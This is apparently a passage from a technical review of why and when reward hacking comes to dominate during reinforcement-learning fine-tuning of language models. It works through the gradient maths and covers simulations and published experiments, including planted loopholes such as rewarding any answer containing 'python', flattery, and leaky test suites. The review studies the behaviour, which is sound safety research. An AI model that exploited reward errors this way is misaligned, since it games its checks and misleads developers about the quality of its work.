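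With good outputs at 20%, a hack would have to start at about 14% to gain on them immediately. The formula for the optimum sets no such minimum, since a higher-scoring hack gains on the good output at every strength of optimisation. But the minimum falls during training. The hack gains on the good output whenever the hack-to-good ratio exceeds (r_g − V)/(r_h − V), and this threshold shrinks to zero as V approaches the good output's score.

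### Which way true reward moves first

Let u_y be the true reward of y and U the policy's average true reward. By the same reasoning as before, raising θ_y by ε changes U by ε p_y(u_y − U). Training moves θ_y at speed p_y(r_y − V), so adding up over all outputs gives

$$\frac{dU}{dt}\;=\;\sum_y p_y^{2}\,(r_y-V)\,(u_y-U)$$

A covariance governs how the KL-penalised optimum first moves, and it is the same sum with p_y in place of p_y². Squaring p_y gives common outputs even more weight than they have in the covariance.

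Suppose a prompt's outputs are initially 20% hacks, 2% good outputs and 78% failures, with the same proxy rewards as before, so that V = 0.216. True reward is 1 for a good output and 0 for a failure. The table shows how much each kind of output contributes to the initial slope of true reward, depending on how bad the hack is.

| Output | Hack as bad as a failure (true reward 0) | Hack worse than a failure (true reward −1) |
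|---|---|---|
| Good | +0.0002 | +0.0003 |
| Hack | −0.0006 | −0.0257 |
| Failure | +0.0026 | −0.0237 |
| Total slope | +0.002 | −0.049 |

If the hack is worthless, true reward rises slowly while hacks become more common. Nearly all of the increase in true reward comes from failures becoming less common, which leaves slightly more probability for good outputs. If the hack is harmful, true reward falls immediately.

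The small positive slope depends on treating all failures as one output. If the 78% consists of thousands of different bad answers, each has a negligible squared probability, and the failure row contributes almost nothing. The totals become −0.0004 and −0.025, so true reward falls in both cases. Good outputs still have a positive advantage, but they lose probability because the hack's logit grows about 13 times as fast as theirs. The covariance doesn't depend on how the failures are grouped, and it is +0.012 when the hack is worthless. So policy-gradient training can lower true reward from the start on a prompt where reweighting by reward would raise it.

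Any individual text is rare in a language model's output, so the equation would predict almost no change in probability if applied to single texts. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, instead describe a model as a mixture of a few fixed strategies. Each strategy has a weight and an average reward, and if the weights come from a softmax, they follow the same equation as the outputs above. This description fits if training changes how often the model uses each strategy but not the strategies themselves.

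They built a model that behaves this way by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on transcripts of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses questions labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model acted as each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct answers to A questions. The model came to act as Alice almost always, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Training had reinforced all of Alice's behavior, including her refusals. The two strategies were designed to be separable, and an ordinary model's hacks and honest solutions may be less distinct.

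### Good first, hack later

Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes what it learns, simulated the choice between honest work and hacking in a 2026 post. The simulated AI can fail, attempt the task faithfully, or hack. Faithful attempts solve 80% of tasks and the hack always works, so the average rewards for these three actions are 0, 0.8 and 1.

When the two rewarded actions start out equally likely, the simulated policy learns the hack. When the hack starts out much less likely, the policy first learns the faithful solution, then switches sharply to the hack after more update steps. The policy always ends up choosing the hack eventually. Geodesic credits the proof of this to Barzdukas and colleagues, who note that it also follows from a more general 2020 result by Mei and colleagues.

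The proof works with the reciprocals v_y = e^{−θ_y}. Since p_y = 1/(v_y Z), where Z is the sum of 1/v over all outputs, the equation for the logits turns into

$$\frac{dv_y}{dt}\;=\;-\frac{r_y-V}{Z}$$

The output's own probability has dropped out. The difference between two reciprocals therefore changes at a speed that depends only on the gap in reward. If we choose the logits so that Z = 1 at the start, each v_y starts at 1/p_y, and

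$$v_h(t)-v_g(t)\;=\;\Big(\frac1{p_h}-\frac1{p_g}\Big)-(r_h-r_g)\int_0^t\frac{d\tau}{Z(\tau)}$$

with p_h and p_g the initial probabilities. The hack overtakes the good output when the right-hand side reaches zero, so it must do so eventually if the integral grows without limit. Barzdukas and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If the integral stayed finite, every reciprocal would settle at a limit, and at least one of the limits would have to be zero. But no reciprocal heading for zero can, under that assumption, shrink faster than 1/t. Z could then grow at most in proportion to t, and the integral of 1/t is infinite.

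The same equations describe how the probabilities change throughout training in a three-output example, where good outputs start at 20%, hacks start at 2%, and failures count as a single output.

| Training time | Good | Hack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0% | 78% |
| 4.3 | 51% | 2.7% | 46% |
| 22 | 94% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 260 | 99% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 895 | 93% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| 945 | 50% | 50% | 0.4% |
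| 1,000 | 5% | 95% | 0.1% |

Good outputs make up more than half of all rollouts almost immediately, and the hack becomes rarer than it was before training. The hack's advantage is positive throughout, but it loses share because the good output's logit grows much faster. The hack starts to gain on the good output at about t = 260, even though its probability is only 0.6%, because V has reached 0.799 by then, which leaves the good output an advantage of only 0.001 against the hack's 0.201.

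The hack rate stays below 3% until after t = 800, then rises from 7% to 95% in about a tenth of the time the run has already taken. A developer who stopped training at t = 500 would have an almost perfect policy and could not tell from the hack rate that further training would bring this reversal.

### Hacks and good outputs with equal scores

When a hack and a correct answer score the same, the KL-penalised optimum keeps the initial ratio of their probabilities, but policy-gradient training does not. If both have advantage A, the log of the good-to-hack ratio changes at rate (p_g − p_h)A, where p_g and p_h are the probabilities of the correct answer and the hack, so the more probable output increases its lead. Geodesic calls these rich-get-richer dynamics. Geodesic and Barzdukas and colleagues both prove that the ratio of the more probable output to the less probable one rises at every moment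 in training.

Barzdukas and colleagues do not say how far the imbalance grows, but in their model it grows without limit. The speeds of the logits add up to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes. The logits of the lower-scoring outputs fall indefinitely, so at least one top scorer's logit must rise indefinitely. Because the difference between top scorers' reciprocals stays constant, only the logit of the top scorer that started out most common can do so. In run B, the harder prompt where hacks outnumbered good answers three to one before training, a check that accepted both equally would eventually leave almost only hacks.

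One of the paper's experiments gives weak support for this effect in a language model. The fine-tuning data mixed three strategies, each of which answers questions dated up to a cutoff year and refuses later ones. The cutoff was 2024 in 80% of the data, 2025 in 15% and 2026 in 5%. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions then rewarded the 2025 and 2026 strategies equally. If their ratio had stayed at three to one, the 2025 strategy could have reached at most 75% of outputs, but it reached 81%. However, the model's ratio after fine-tuning may have differed from the ratio in the data.

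### Reward errors that make little difference

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit equation to sort reward errors, meaning disagreements between proxy and true reward, by their effect on training. Some errors are benign, some are harmful, and some make true reward grow faster.

A reward model's error is usually benign if the proxy reward it gives the output is below the policy's initial average. Exact gradient ascent never lowers V, so an output that starts below average stays below average, and its own term in the equation pushes its logit down throughout training. If the average is 0.5, for example, it hardly matters whether the reward model scores a nonsensical answer at 0 or 0.1. The exception is when the reward model wrongly scores an excellent output below the average, because training will then suppress an output it should make more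 likely.

Errors on rare outputs are also benign, for a limited time. Let the proxy and true rewards, both between −1 and 1, differ only on a set of outputs with initial probability p, and by at most D. Compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward. Shang and colleagues prove that the two never differ by more than ε in the probability of any event up to time T, provided that

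$$p\;\le\;\frac{2\,\varepsilon}{D\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

where B = 1 for unrelated outputs. The proof first shows that a rare set can grow only slowly, because its share multiplies by at most e^{4B²T}. While the set is rare it contributes little to the gradient, so the two runs receive nearly the same updates.

Because of the exponential, this guarantee holds only for a very short time. Suppose a hack scores 1 with a true reward of 0, so D = 1, and allow a difference of 5 percentage points. For T = 1, the hack's initial probability must be below about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. For T = 4, roughly when good outputs reach half of all rollouts in the example above, it must be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the example, a hack that started at 2% stayed rare for about two hundred times as long as the guarantee covers.

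### Stalling at a mediocre output

An output can cause harm without having the top score. Shang and colleagues consider a best output, a mediocre one that scores above the initial average, and a set of bad ones. If the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best, training shifts probability to it first and can stay there arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough initially.

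In the first stage of the proof, the mediocre output's logit grows much faster than the best output's, despite its smaller advantage, so the best output loses probability until the mediocre output has nearly all of it. In the second stage, the gradient almost vanishes because the mediocre output's advantage is close to zero and every other output is rare. If p* is the best output's initial probability, the time needed to reach near-optimal reward is at least proportional to p*^{−14/13}.

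Now suppose the proxy gives the mediocre output the lowest possible score. Only the best output has a positive advantage, so its probability rises from the start, and the time needed is at most proportional to 1/p*. This is the paper's beneficial error, because scoring the mediocre output too low gets the policy to the best one sooner.

The theorem covers only extreme starting points. It applies only when the mediocre output starts with a probability above 80%. With the rewards used in the paper's simulations (1, 0.8 and −1), the best output must also start below about one in a million. At that probability, the two time bounds differ by a factor of only about 3, ignoring constants. The effect also occurs well outside these conditions. In a simulation where the best output started at 5% and the mediocre one at 50%, the policy still concentrated on the mediocre output and stagnated.

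Whether the stall delays or prolongs reward hacking depends on which output has the mediocre score. In the table above, the good output is mediocre and the hack scores highest, so the stall delays hacking. If the labels are swapped, so that the hack scores 0.8 and starts at 20% while the good output scores 1 and starts at 2%, hacks pass half of all rollouts at about t = 4, and good outputs don't overtake them until t = 945. Shang and colleagues list this as a harmful error separate from ordinary reward hacking, since the proxy still ranks the good output first and unlimited training would find it. A reward model can therefore cause early and long-lasting hacking even when it scores a good answer above the hack, as long as the hack scores above average and is more common than the good answer on that prompt.

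Checking the reward's variance before training would not reveal this stall. Earlier work showed that training is slow when the initial policy's outputs all receive similar rewards. But in the theorem's setting, the initial variance is higher under the reward that causes the stall. The variance collapses later, once the policy mostly produces the mediocre output.

### Outputs that resemble each other

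To allow for parameters that outputs share, Shang and colleagues give each output a feature vector φ, a list of numbers that describes it, and compute its logit as the inner product of φ with the model's parameters. The logit of y then changes at speed

$$p_y\,(r_y-V)\,\lVert\phi_y\rVert^2\;+\;\sum_{z\ne y}p_z\,(r_z-V)\,\langle\phi_z,\phi_y\rangle$$

The first term is the earlier equation multiplied by the squared length of the vector. The sum adds what y gains or loses when training changes other outputs, in proportion to how much they resemble y.

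If good outputs are again at 20% and hacks at 2%, and their vectors have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5, the hack's logit grows at 0.016 + 0.5 × 0.124 = 0.078. This is almost five times as fast as before, and most of the growth comes from reinforcing good outputs. The good output's logit still grows faster, but the gap between the two widens half as quickly as before.

The order can reverse when the vectors have unequal lengths. If the inner product exceeds the squared length of the good output's vector, each reinforcement of the good output raises the hack's logit more than the good output's. Shang and colleagues prove that when the top scorer has the longer vector in this sense, the common mediocre output no longer delays it, and the time to reach near-maximal reward is again at most a multiple of 1/p*. If the top scorer is a hack, training no longer has a period of safety. This could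 happen where a hack is an exaggerated form of good behaviour, such as reassurance that becomes flattery.

Opposed features make the stall last longer. When the features of the mediocre and the best output have a negative inner product, reinforcing one output pushes the other down. From some starting points, the policy never gets past the mediocre output's reward, even though some parameter setting would make the best output almost certain.

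Giving undesirable outputs a low score can also backfire when they resemble good ones. If the mediocre and best outputs are similar enough, lowering the probability of the mediocre one also lowers that of the best one, and Shang and colleagues prove that training then never reaches near-optimal reward. By the same reasoning, a heavy penalty on a hack that closely resembles good answers could keep the policy from learning those answers.

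These results assume logits that are linear in fixed features, whereas a real network's features change as it trains. They also assume a single prompt, so they don't cover how a hack learned on one task spreads to another. Shang and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications and cite their experiments with reward models and partial credit as evidence that the insights carry over. The remaining simplification is the use of exact gradients, which leaves out a source of early hacking that Geodesic's simulations include.

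### The effect of small batches

In practice, each update uses a finite group of rollouts. Geodesic simulated RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with those of the others in its group. If an output appears in the group, its logit moves by its share of the group times the difference between its reward and the group's average. If it doesn't appear, its logit doesn't change.

With small groups and a high learning rate, runs from the same starting point ended in widely different places. From some starting points, the exact gradient led to the faithful solution within the simulated number of steps, but a fraction of the sampled runs led to hacking. When a hack is sampled early, the update raises its probability, which makes another hack more likely in the next group. Larger groups and a lower learning rate brought the runs closer to the path of the exact gradient.

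If good outputs have a probability of 20% and hacks 2%, a group of eight rollouts contains a hack about 15% of the time. About 3% of the time, it contains a hack and no good output, so the update reinforces only the hack. With one hack and seven failures, the hack's logit rises by 7/64, or 0.11, times the learning rate, compared with 0.016 times the learning rate under the exact gradient. Most groups contain no hack and leave its logit unchanged, so these jumps average out over many small steps but may not over a few large ones.

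A safe average path therefore doesn't guarantee that each run is safe, and hacking can dominate early in one run but not in another that differs only in its random seed. Geodesic warns that its simulations are meant to build intuition and don't prove that language models behave this way. It leaves open how the results change with many tasks, more than three actions, or a policy that isn't a simple softmax.

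### Rare hacks at the optimum and during training

The formula for the optimum implies that rarity gives little protection against reward hacking. Catastrophic Goodhart is the extreme case, in which outputs too rare to notice supply the whole gain in reward. The bound of Shang and colleagues, however, implies that rare errors are negligible. Both results are correct because they take different limits. Enough training without a KL penalty always makes the highest-scoring hack dominant if its starting frequency is fixed, but a hack can be rare enough to make no difference within a fixed amount of training.

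The natural gradient links the two. It is a variant of gradient ascent that measures the size of an update by how much the output probabilities change, rather than how much the logits change. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that under this rule the factor p_y disappears and each logit grows at rate r_y. The policy at time t is then the initial policy reweighted by e^{t r}, which is exactly the KL-penalised optimum for β = 1/t. A natural-gradient run therefore passes through all the optima in order of decreasing β, while an ordinary policy-gradient run follows a different path.

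Rarity affects the two routes very differently. The table shows when a hack that scores 1 overtakes a good output that scores 0.8 and starts at 20% probability.

| Hack's initial frequency | Natural gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.5 | 945 |
| 0.2% | 23 | about 130,000 |

The columns use different units of time, so values can be compared only within a column. Making the hack ten times rarer doubles the delay under the natural gradient, where the delay depends on the log odds. Under the ordinary gradient, the delay grows more than a hundredfold, because it scales roughly with the inverse square of the hack's frequency.

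Common algorithms fall somewhere between these columns. GRPO, a widely used relative of RLOO, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Geodesic treats this as a rescaling of the learning rate, but the scale changes during the run. In a group with seven good outputs rewarded 0.8 and one hack rewarded 1, the hack's raw advantage is 0.175, and dividing by the standard deviation raises it to 2.6. The result would be the same if the hack's lead were 0.002 instead of 0.2. GRPO therefore amplifies small differences when the policy has settled on one kind of output, which should shorten any stall, including one that was delaying a hack.

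A KL penalty can keep hacks from overtaking good outputs, however long training continues. If good outputs start at 20% and hacks at 2%, and hacks score 0.2 higher, hacks outnumber good outputs at the optimum only if the penalty coefficient β is below 0.2/ln 10, or about 0.087. Above that value, good outputs remain the majority of high-scoring outputs. Below it, they stay ahead only while the policy is still moving toward the optimum, and how long that lasts depends on the algorithm, the batch size and how closely the hack resembles the good outputs.

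## Theory: which reward errors give hacks a head start

A hack has a head start when the initial policy already produces it often and the reward consistently scores it highly. Whether such hacks exist depends more on which outputs the reward scores wrongly than on how many it scores wrongly.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 1% of the initial policy's outputs on a hard prompt are good, and an automatic check accepts 95% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, the check accepts 95 good and 495 bad, so only 16% of rewarded outputs are good. If training uses groups of eight outputs, about four in five of the groups that earn any reward earn it only for bad outputs.

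Good outputs still come to dominate if the errors are random, meaning that every bad output has the same 5% chance of passing. Each kind of bad output then has an average reward of 0.05, slightly below the policy's average of 0.059, while good outputs average 0.95. Training often reinforces bad outputs, but on average it pushes each kind down 19 times for every time it pushes it up.

Suppose instead that the errors are systematic, and the accepted bad outputs are all programs that use one trick, which always passes. The error rates are the same as before, but the trick earns an average reward of 1, compared with 0.95 for good outputs, and starts out five times as common as they are. Under the policy-gradient equation, its logit initially grows at 0.0495 × 0.941 ≈ 0.047, compared with 0.01 × 0.891 ≈ 0.009 for good outputs. If we count all failures as one output and solve the equations, the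 trick reaches half of all rollouts at about t = 12, and good outputs never exceed 3%. With random errors, good outputs reach half at about t = 60.

If the check's false rejections were systematic too, the good outputs it accepts would also pass every time, and the trick would lose its small lead in reward. The trick would still win because it started out more common.

### A threshold for random errors

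Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how much random error training can tolerate. They group a model's outputs on a prompt into a few recurring ways of reasoning, some correct and some wrong, and give the check two error rates. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance that a wrong output passes, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance that a correct one does. The difference between them, known as Youden's index, is

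$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

This is also the difference in average reward between correct and wrong outputs. GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. If p is the probability of a wrong output and there is one correct and one wrong way of reasoning, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \;=\; -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the speed of the logit, and the other from converting a change in the logit into a change in probability. Everything except J is positive, so J alone sets the direction. Wrong outputs die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below. At exactly zero there is no systematic movement. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with positive J changes the rate of learning but not its fate.

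They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps. They flipped the test results at random and averaged five runs for each setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
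| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction near J = 0 is clear. The claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged is less well supported, because the runs with positive J ended at quite different accuracies and may not have converged. In the two runs at J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper connects this difference to its late-training rates, but the model predicts the opposite there, with faster final convergence when there are no false negatives. The equation's early behaviour fits the runs better. With 87% of outputs wrong, σ is about 0.19 when the errors are all false negatives and 0.44 when they are all false positives, so learning should start more than twice as fast with false negatives.

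The model uses one false-positive rate for all wrong outputs. Every wrong way of reasoning then has the same below-average reward, and the most common one loses probability fastest. If the reward errors are systematic, the wrong outputs that pass gain probability and replace those that fail, so the false-positive rate rises.

Rad and colleagues allow for changing error rates and say that the current J still gives the current direction of learning. This is true for the natural gradient, but not in general for ordinary policy-gradient updates. In the worked example, J starts at 0.90 whether the errors are random or systematic. In the systematic case, J is still about 0.44 when the trick reaches half of all rollouts, and good outputs begin to lose probability soon afterwards, when J is about 0.4. J turns negative only when the trick makes up more than 95% of the wrong outputs. A developer would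 therefore get no warning from measuring J before training, and even tracking it throughout would give a warning only after good outputs had begun to lose probability.

### What systematic errors do in practice

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums of decimal numbers, where they could always compute the right answer. They then corrupted the check in various ways. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random slowed training but reduced final accuracy only a little. Qwen reached 82%, compared with 86% with a perfect check, and OLMo reached 87%, compared with 94%.

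Accepting any answer that contained the word "python" taught both models to write Python-like code with a made-up result. Accuracy fell from about 21% to 0.6% for Qwen and from about 16% to 2% for OLMo. This happened even though the false-positive rate was very low at first, which put J near 1, far better than the 0.5 of the harmless random errors. When any answer that contained "Certainly" was accepted, accuracy instead plateaued at 64% for Qwen and 54% for OLMo. The models opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly, but once every answer earned full reward, they had nothing more to learn from.

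To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it. A positive value means that these outputs tend to be more accurate than the rest. They then rewarded one three-word phrase per run, choosing phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's initial outputs. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
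|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The first two phrases go with similarly poor answers, but only the more common one took over. The model learned to repeat its instructions, which contain the phrase, and stopped answering. With the rarer phrase, the model came to favor correct answers and the phrase disappeared. The phrase that led to collapse was initially about twice as common as the one that left training nearly normal, though phrases also differ in how easily a model can learn to produce them. In an extreme case, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the loophole had no effect.

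Neither model exploited the "python" loophole when it was changed to work only 50% of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first, as it had before, then began to recover after about step 100. This resembles the theoretical stall at a mediocre output, which here is the hack.

These experiments used planted errors that any output could exploit in the same way, but the errors in real test suites can be more scattered. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 basic Python tasks, using the roughly three tests that came with each task. A second set of runs instead used about a hundred newer tests per task. A rollout counted as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the newer ones.

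False positives were common from the start and barely increased, from 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. They averaged 46% on the 77 tasks where samples from the untrained model had already exposed weak tests. In an exploratory audit, Zhang judged about half of them to be wrong programs and attributed most of the rest to faults in the newer tests. After 400 steps, the models trained on the weaker tests scored 0.2 percentage points lower on held-out problems, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on that gap.

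In 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so training did reinforce wrong code. But there was no single trick to reinforce, and on the task that produced false positives most persistently, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The theory predicts that hacks grow slowly in that case, because each program is rare and receives no more reward than a correct one. Hacks can therefore be a large share of accepted outputs from the first step even though training does little to cause it. Two other model families of similar size showed the same pattern, though larger models or longer runs might not.

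### Coverage and mislabelled comparisons

In RLHF, random errors can become systematic before reinforcement learning begins. A rater who by chance prefers the worse of two answers makes a random error. A reward model fitted to that comparison then gives the same wrong score to every similar rollout.

The error survives unless enough other comparisons outweigh it. If one answer's true reward is 1 point higher than another's, the standard S-shaped curve implies that raters prefer the worse answer 27% of the time. The majority verdict is wrong 12% of the time with five comparisons and 0.7% with 25. The surviving errors are therefore concentrated on outputs with few comparisons.

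*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two types of reward hacking that arise when an output appears rarely in the data. In *Type I reward hacking*, a poor output looks better than it is, and training makes it too likely. In *Type II*, a good output looks worse than it is, and training damages an initial policy that was already producing it. The paper studies methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which fit the policy to a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model or any new sampling.

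The examples have three possible outputs, A, B and C. The policy gives each a probability proportional to e^θ, with θ between 0 and 1, so no output can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as another. Each of N comparisons pits A against C with probability 1/N, and A against B otherwise. There is at least a 37% chance that C appears exactly once and, if it does, a 27% chance that this comparison comes out wrong. The chance of both is about 10% or more, however large the dataset. The proof makes the task easier by assuming the algorithm already has the correct values of θ for A and B, so it only has to learn the value for C.

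| Example | True reward of A, B, C | Initial probabilities | True reward before | True reward after DPO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, first | 1, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Type I, second | 1, 1, 0 | 42%, 42%, 16% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Type II | 0, 0, 1 | 21%, 21%, 58% | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

In the first example, the wrong comparison favours C, but true reward still rises because A and C both go from 33% to 42% while B falls. It rises less than it could have.

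The other two examples produce early failure. In the second example, one comparison that wrongly favours C raises its probability from 16% to 33%. In the Type II example, C is the good output, and one comparison against it cuts its probability from 58% to 33%. In both, DPO's objective moves θ for C in only one direction, so true reward falls from the first step. Both policies end with a KL divergence of only about 0.1 nats from where they started.

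Both also started as the best policy available, so the data contained no correct training signal to offset the wrong one. That matters more than whether the error overrates a bad output or underrates a good one, and it is consistent with the earlier covariance result for policies that start out decent.

DPO includes a coefficient for staying close to the initial policy, but no positive value of it prevents the failure in these examples. A single comparison that no other comparison contradicts keeps pushing the probabilities of the two outputs apart until θ reaches its limit. In RLHF with a separate reward model whose scores are bounded, a strong enough KL penalty would limit the damage. This protection would still be imprecise, because closeness to the initial policy doesn't indicate which outputs the data cover.

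These examples suggest that hacking can dominate early in RLHF when the policy often produces outputs that the comparisons rarely include. Comparisons collected from the initial policy protect against this early on, because its common outputs get the most labels and the remaining chance errors fall mainly on rare ones. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' answers lose this protection. Rashidinejad and Tian note that their results don't contradict earlier guarantees for DPO-like methods, because those guarantees assume that the data came from the initial policy.

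More coverage reduces only errors that arise by chance. If raters consistently prefer flattery, a thousand more comparisons will train the reward model to score it highly more reliably. Caution about poorly covered outputs can also steer training away from good ones. The paper's first remedy, POWER, favours outputs that the data cover well. It finds the best policy in both Type I examples but still ends at 0.33 in the Type II example, because the good output there is poorly covered. To deal with Type II, the paper adds a second technique that gradually weakens the influence of untrustworthy labels.

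### Reward variance

A reward model can rank outputs correctly and still give the policy very little to learn from. In the simple softmax model, exact policy-gradient training without a KL penalty raises the average proxy reward V at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \;=\; \sum_y p_y^2\,(r_y - V)^2$$

If every common output scores close to V, this rate is close to zero, even when the small differences rank the outputs perfectly.

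*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for general language models. *Reward variance* is the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's own outputs to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting that variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

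A second theorem compares two reward models. One ranks every pair of outputs correctly but gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to produce, so true reward can take arbitrarily long to rise. The other ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives one good output a much higher score than the rest, so the time true reward takes to rise is at most proportional to the inverse of that output's initial probability. A third theorem shows that which reward model is better can depend on the initial policy, because reward variance depends on what the policy produces.

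In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, with a large reward model standing in for true reward. They built five proxies from comparisons of the policy's own answers for between 0% and 100% of the prompts, and from a public dataset for the rest. They also made a version of the true reward that compressed the differences between answers but kept every ranking, so it was still perfectly accurate. This version had the lowest variance, 0.11 compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the proxies, and it raised true reward more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one proxy did better than training on the true reward. Over longer training, true reward under a proxy levelled off sooner and could fall.

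The first theorem applies to hacks as well as good outputs because it holds for any reward function, including one that gives 1 to hacks and 0 to everything else. Low reward variance therefore sets a minimum time for either to spread. Under the training rule the theorem covers, hacks can't spread quickly if the reward model barely separates the initial policy's outputs.

High reward variance allows the policy to change quickly, but it doesn't determine which outputs become more likely. In the ibuprofen example, with 20% good answers and 2% hacks, the variance is 0.11. Swapping the two frequencies raises it to 0.14, although hacks now outnumber good answers ten to one. Razin and colleagues saw the same problem with the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B. It had the highest variance for every policy they tried and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and true reward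 didn't rise to match. In the Pythia experiment, variance alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, while a combination of variance and accuracy reached 0.94.

GRPO complicates this because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which mostly removes the delay when a reward model shrinks every difference by the same factor. If the remaining differences are mostly error, the division enlarges that error too. Razin and colleagues found similar results using GRPO with public reward models, but they measured average rewards and did not count hacks, so their experiments don't show whether a high-variance reward speeds up hacks more than it speeds up good outputs.

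Poor coverage affects both accuracy and variance. The proxy trained only on the public dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly but 59% of pairs from the policy itself, and its variance was 0.31. The proxy trained only on the policy's own answers ranked 63% of the public pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly, with a variance of 0.63. A developer who chose by accuracy on the public data would have picked the first proxy. Policies trained with reward models like that one, with lower accuracy on the policy's own pairs and lower variance, learned poorly and tended to hack the reward.

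## Experiments with learned reward models and AI judges

Most experiments with learned rewards use a large model in place of human judges so that researchers can measure both proxy and true reward throughout training. The best-known experiments show true reward rising before it falls, but their design makes an early rise more likely. Later experiments suggest that some flaws in a reward, such as a preference for long answers, affect training early, although the flaws that policies exploited earliest were not always the most harmful.

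### A large model in place of people

In the standard design, a large "gold" reward model defines true reward. Researchers sample pairs of answers, use the gold model to label the better answer in each pair, and train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels. They then optimise the policy against the proxy and score its outputs with both models. As in ordinary RLHF, the proxy makes errors because its data and capacity are limited, but here researchers can easily compute the true reward of every output.

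Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies ranging from 3 million to 3 billion. They used the gold model's scores to label 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers to written instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The main policy was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters. They optimised it with either best-of-n sampling or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that restrains how far each update moves the policy. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

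They set the initial policy's average score to 0 and measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

with a and b fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, and the RL curve at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a PPO run whose true reward peaked at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

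Larger proxies delayed the decline. For RL, the same value of *a* fit proxies of every size, while *b* shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. If *a* = 1, for example, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.4 to 1.8.

More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but making four passes through the same data did not raise it at all.

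### What the fit implies near the start

Let x be the distance travelled as a fraction of the distance to the peak. The RL formula then becomes

$$\frac{R}{R_{\text{peak}}} = x\,(1-\ln x)$$

whatever the values of a and b. Half of the gain arrives in the first 19% of the distance, which is only 3.5% of the KL divergence. True reward rises most steeply at the very first moment, so if the formula held there, average true reward could never start by falling.

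But for every positive b, the formula requires true reward to rise at first, because −b ln d grows without limit as d approaches zero and outweighs a. If hacks lowered true reward from the first step, the only sign would be that the formula fit the data poorly.

The formula also ranks the proxies backwards at small distances. Below 1 nat, ln d is negative, so a larger b gives a higher gold score, and the smaller, less accurate proxies have larger values of b. A worse reward model is unlikely to do better over the first nat.

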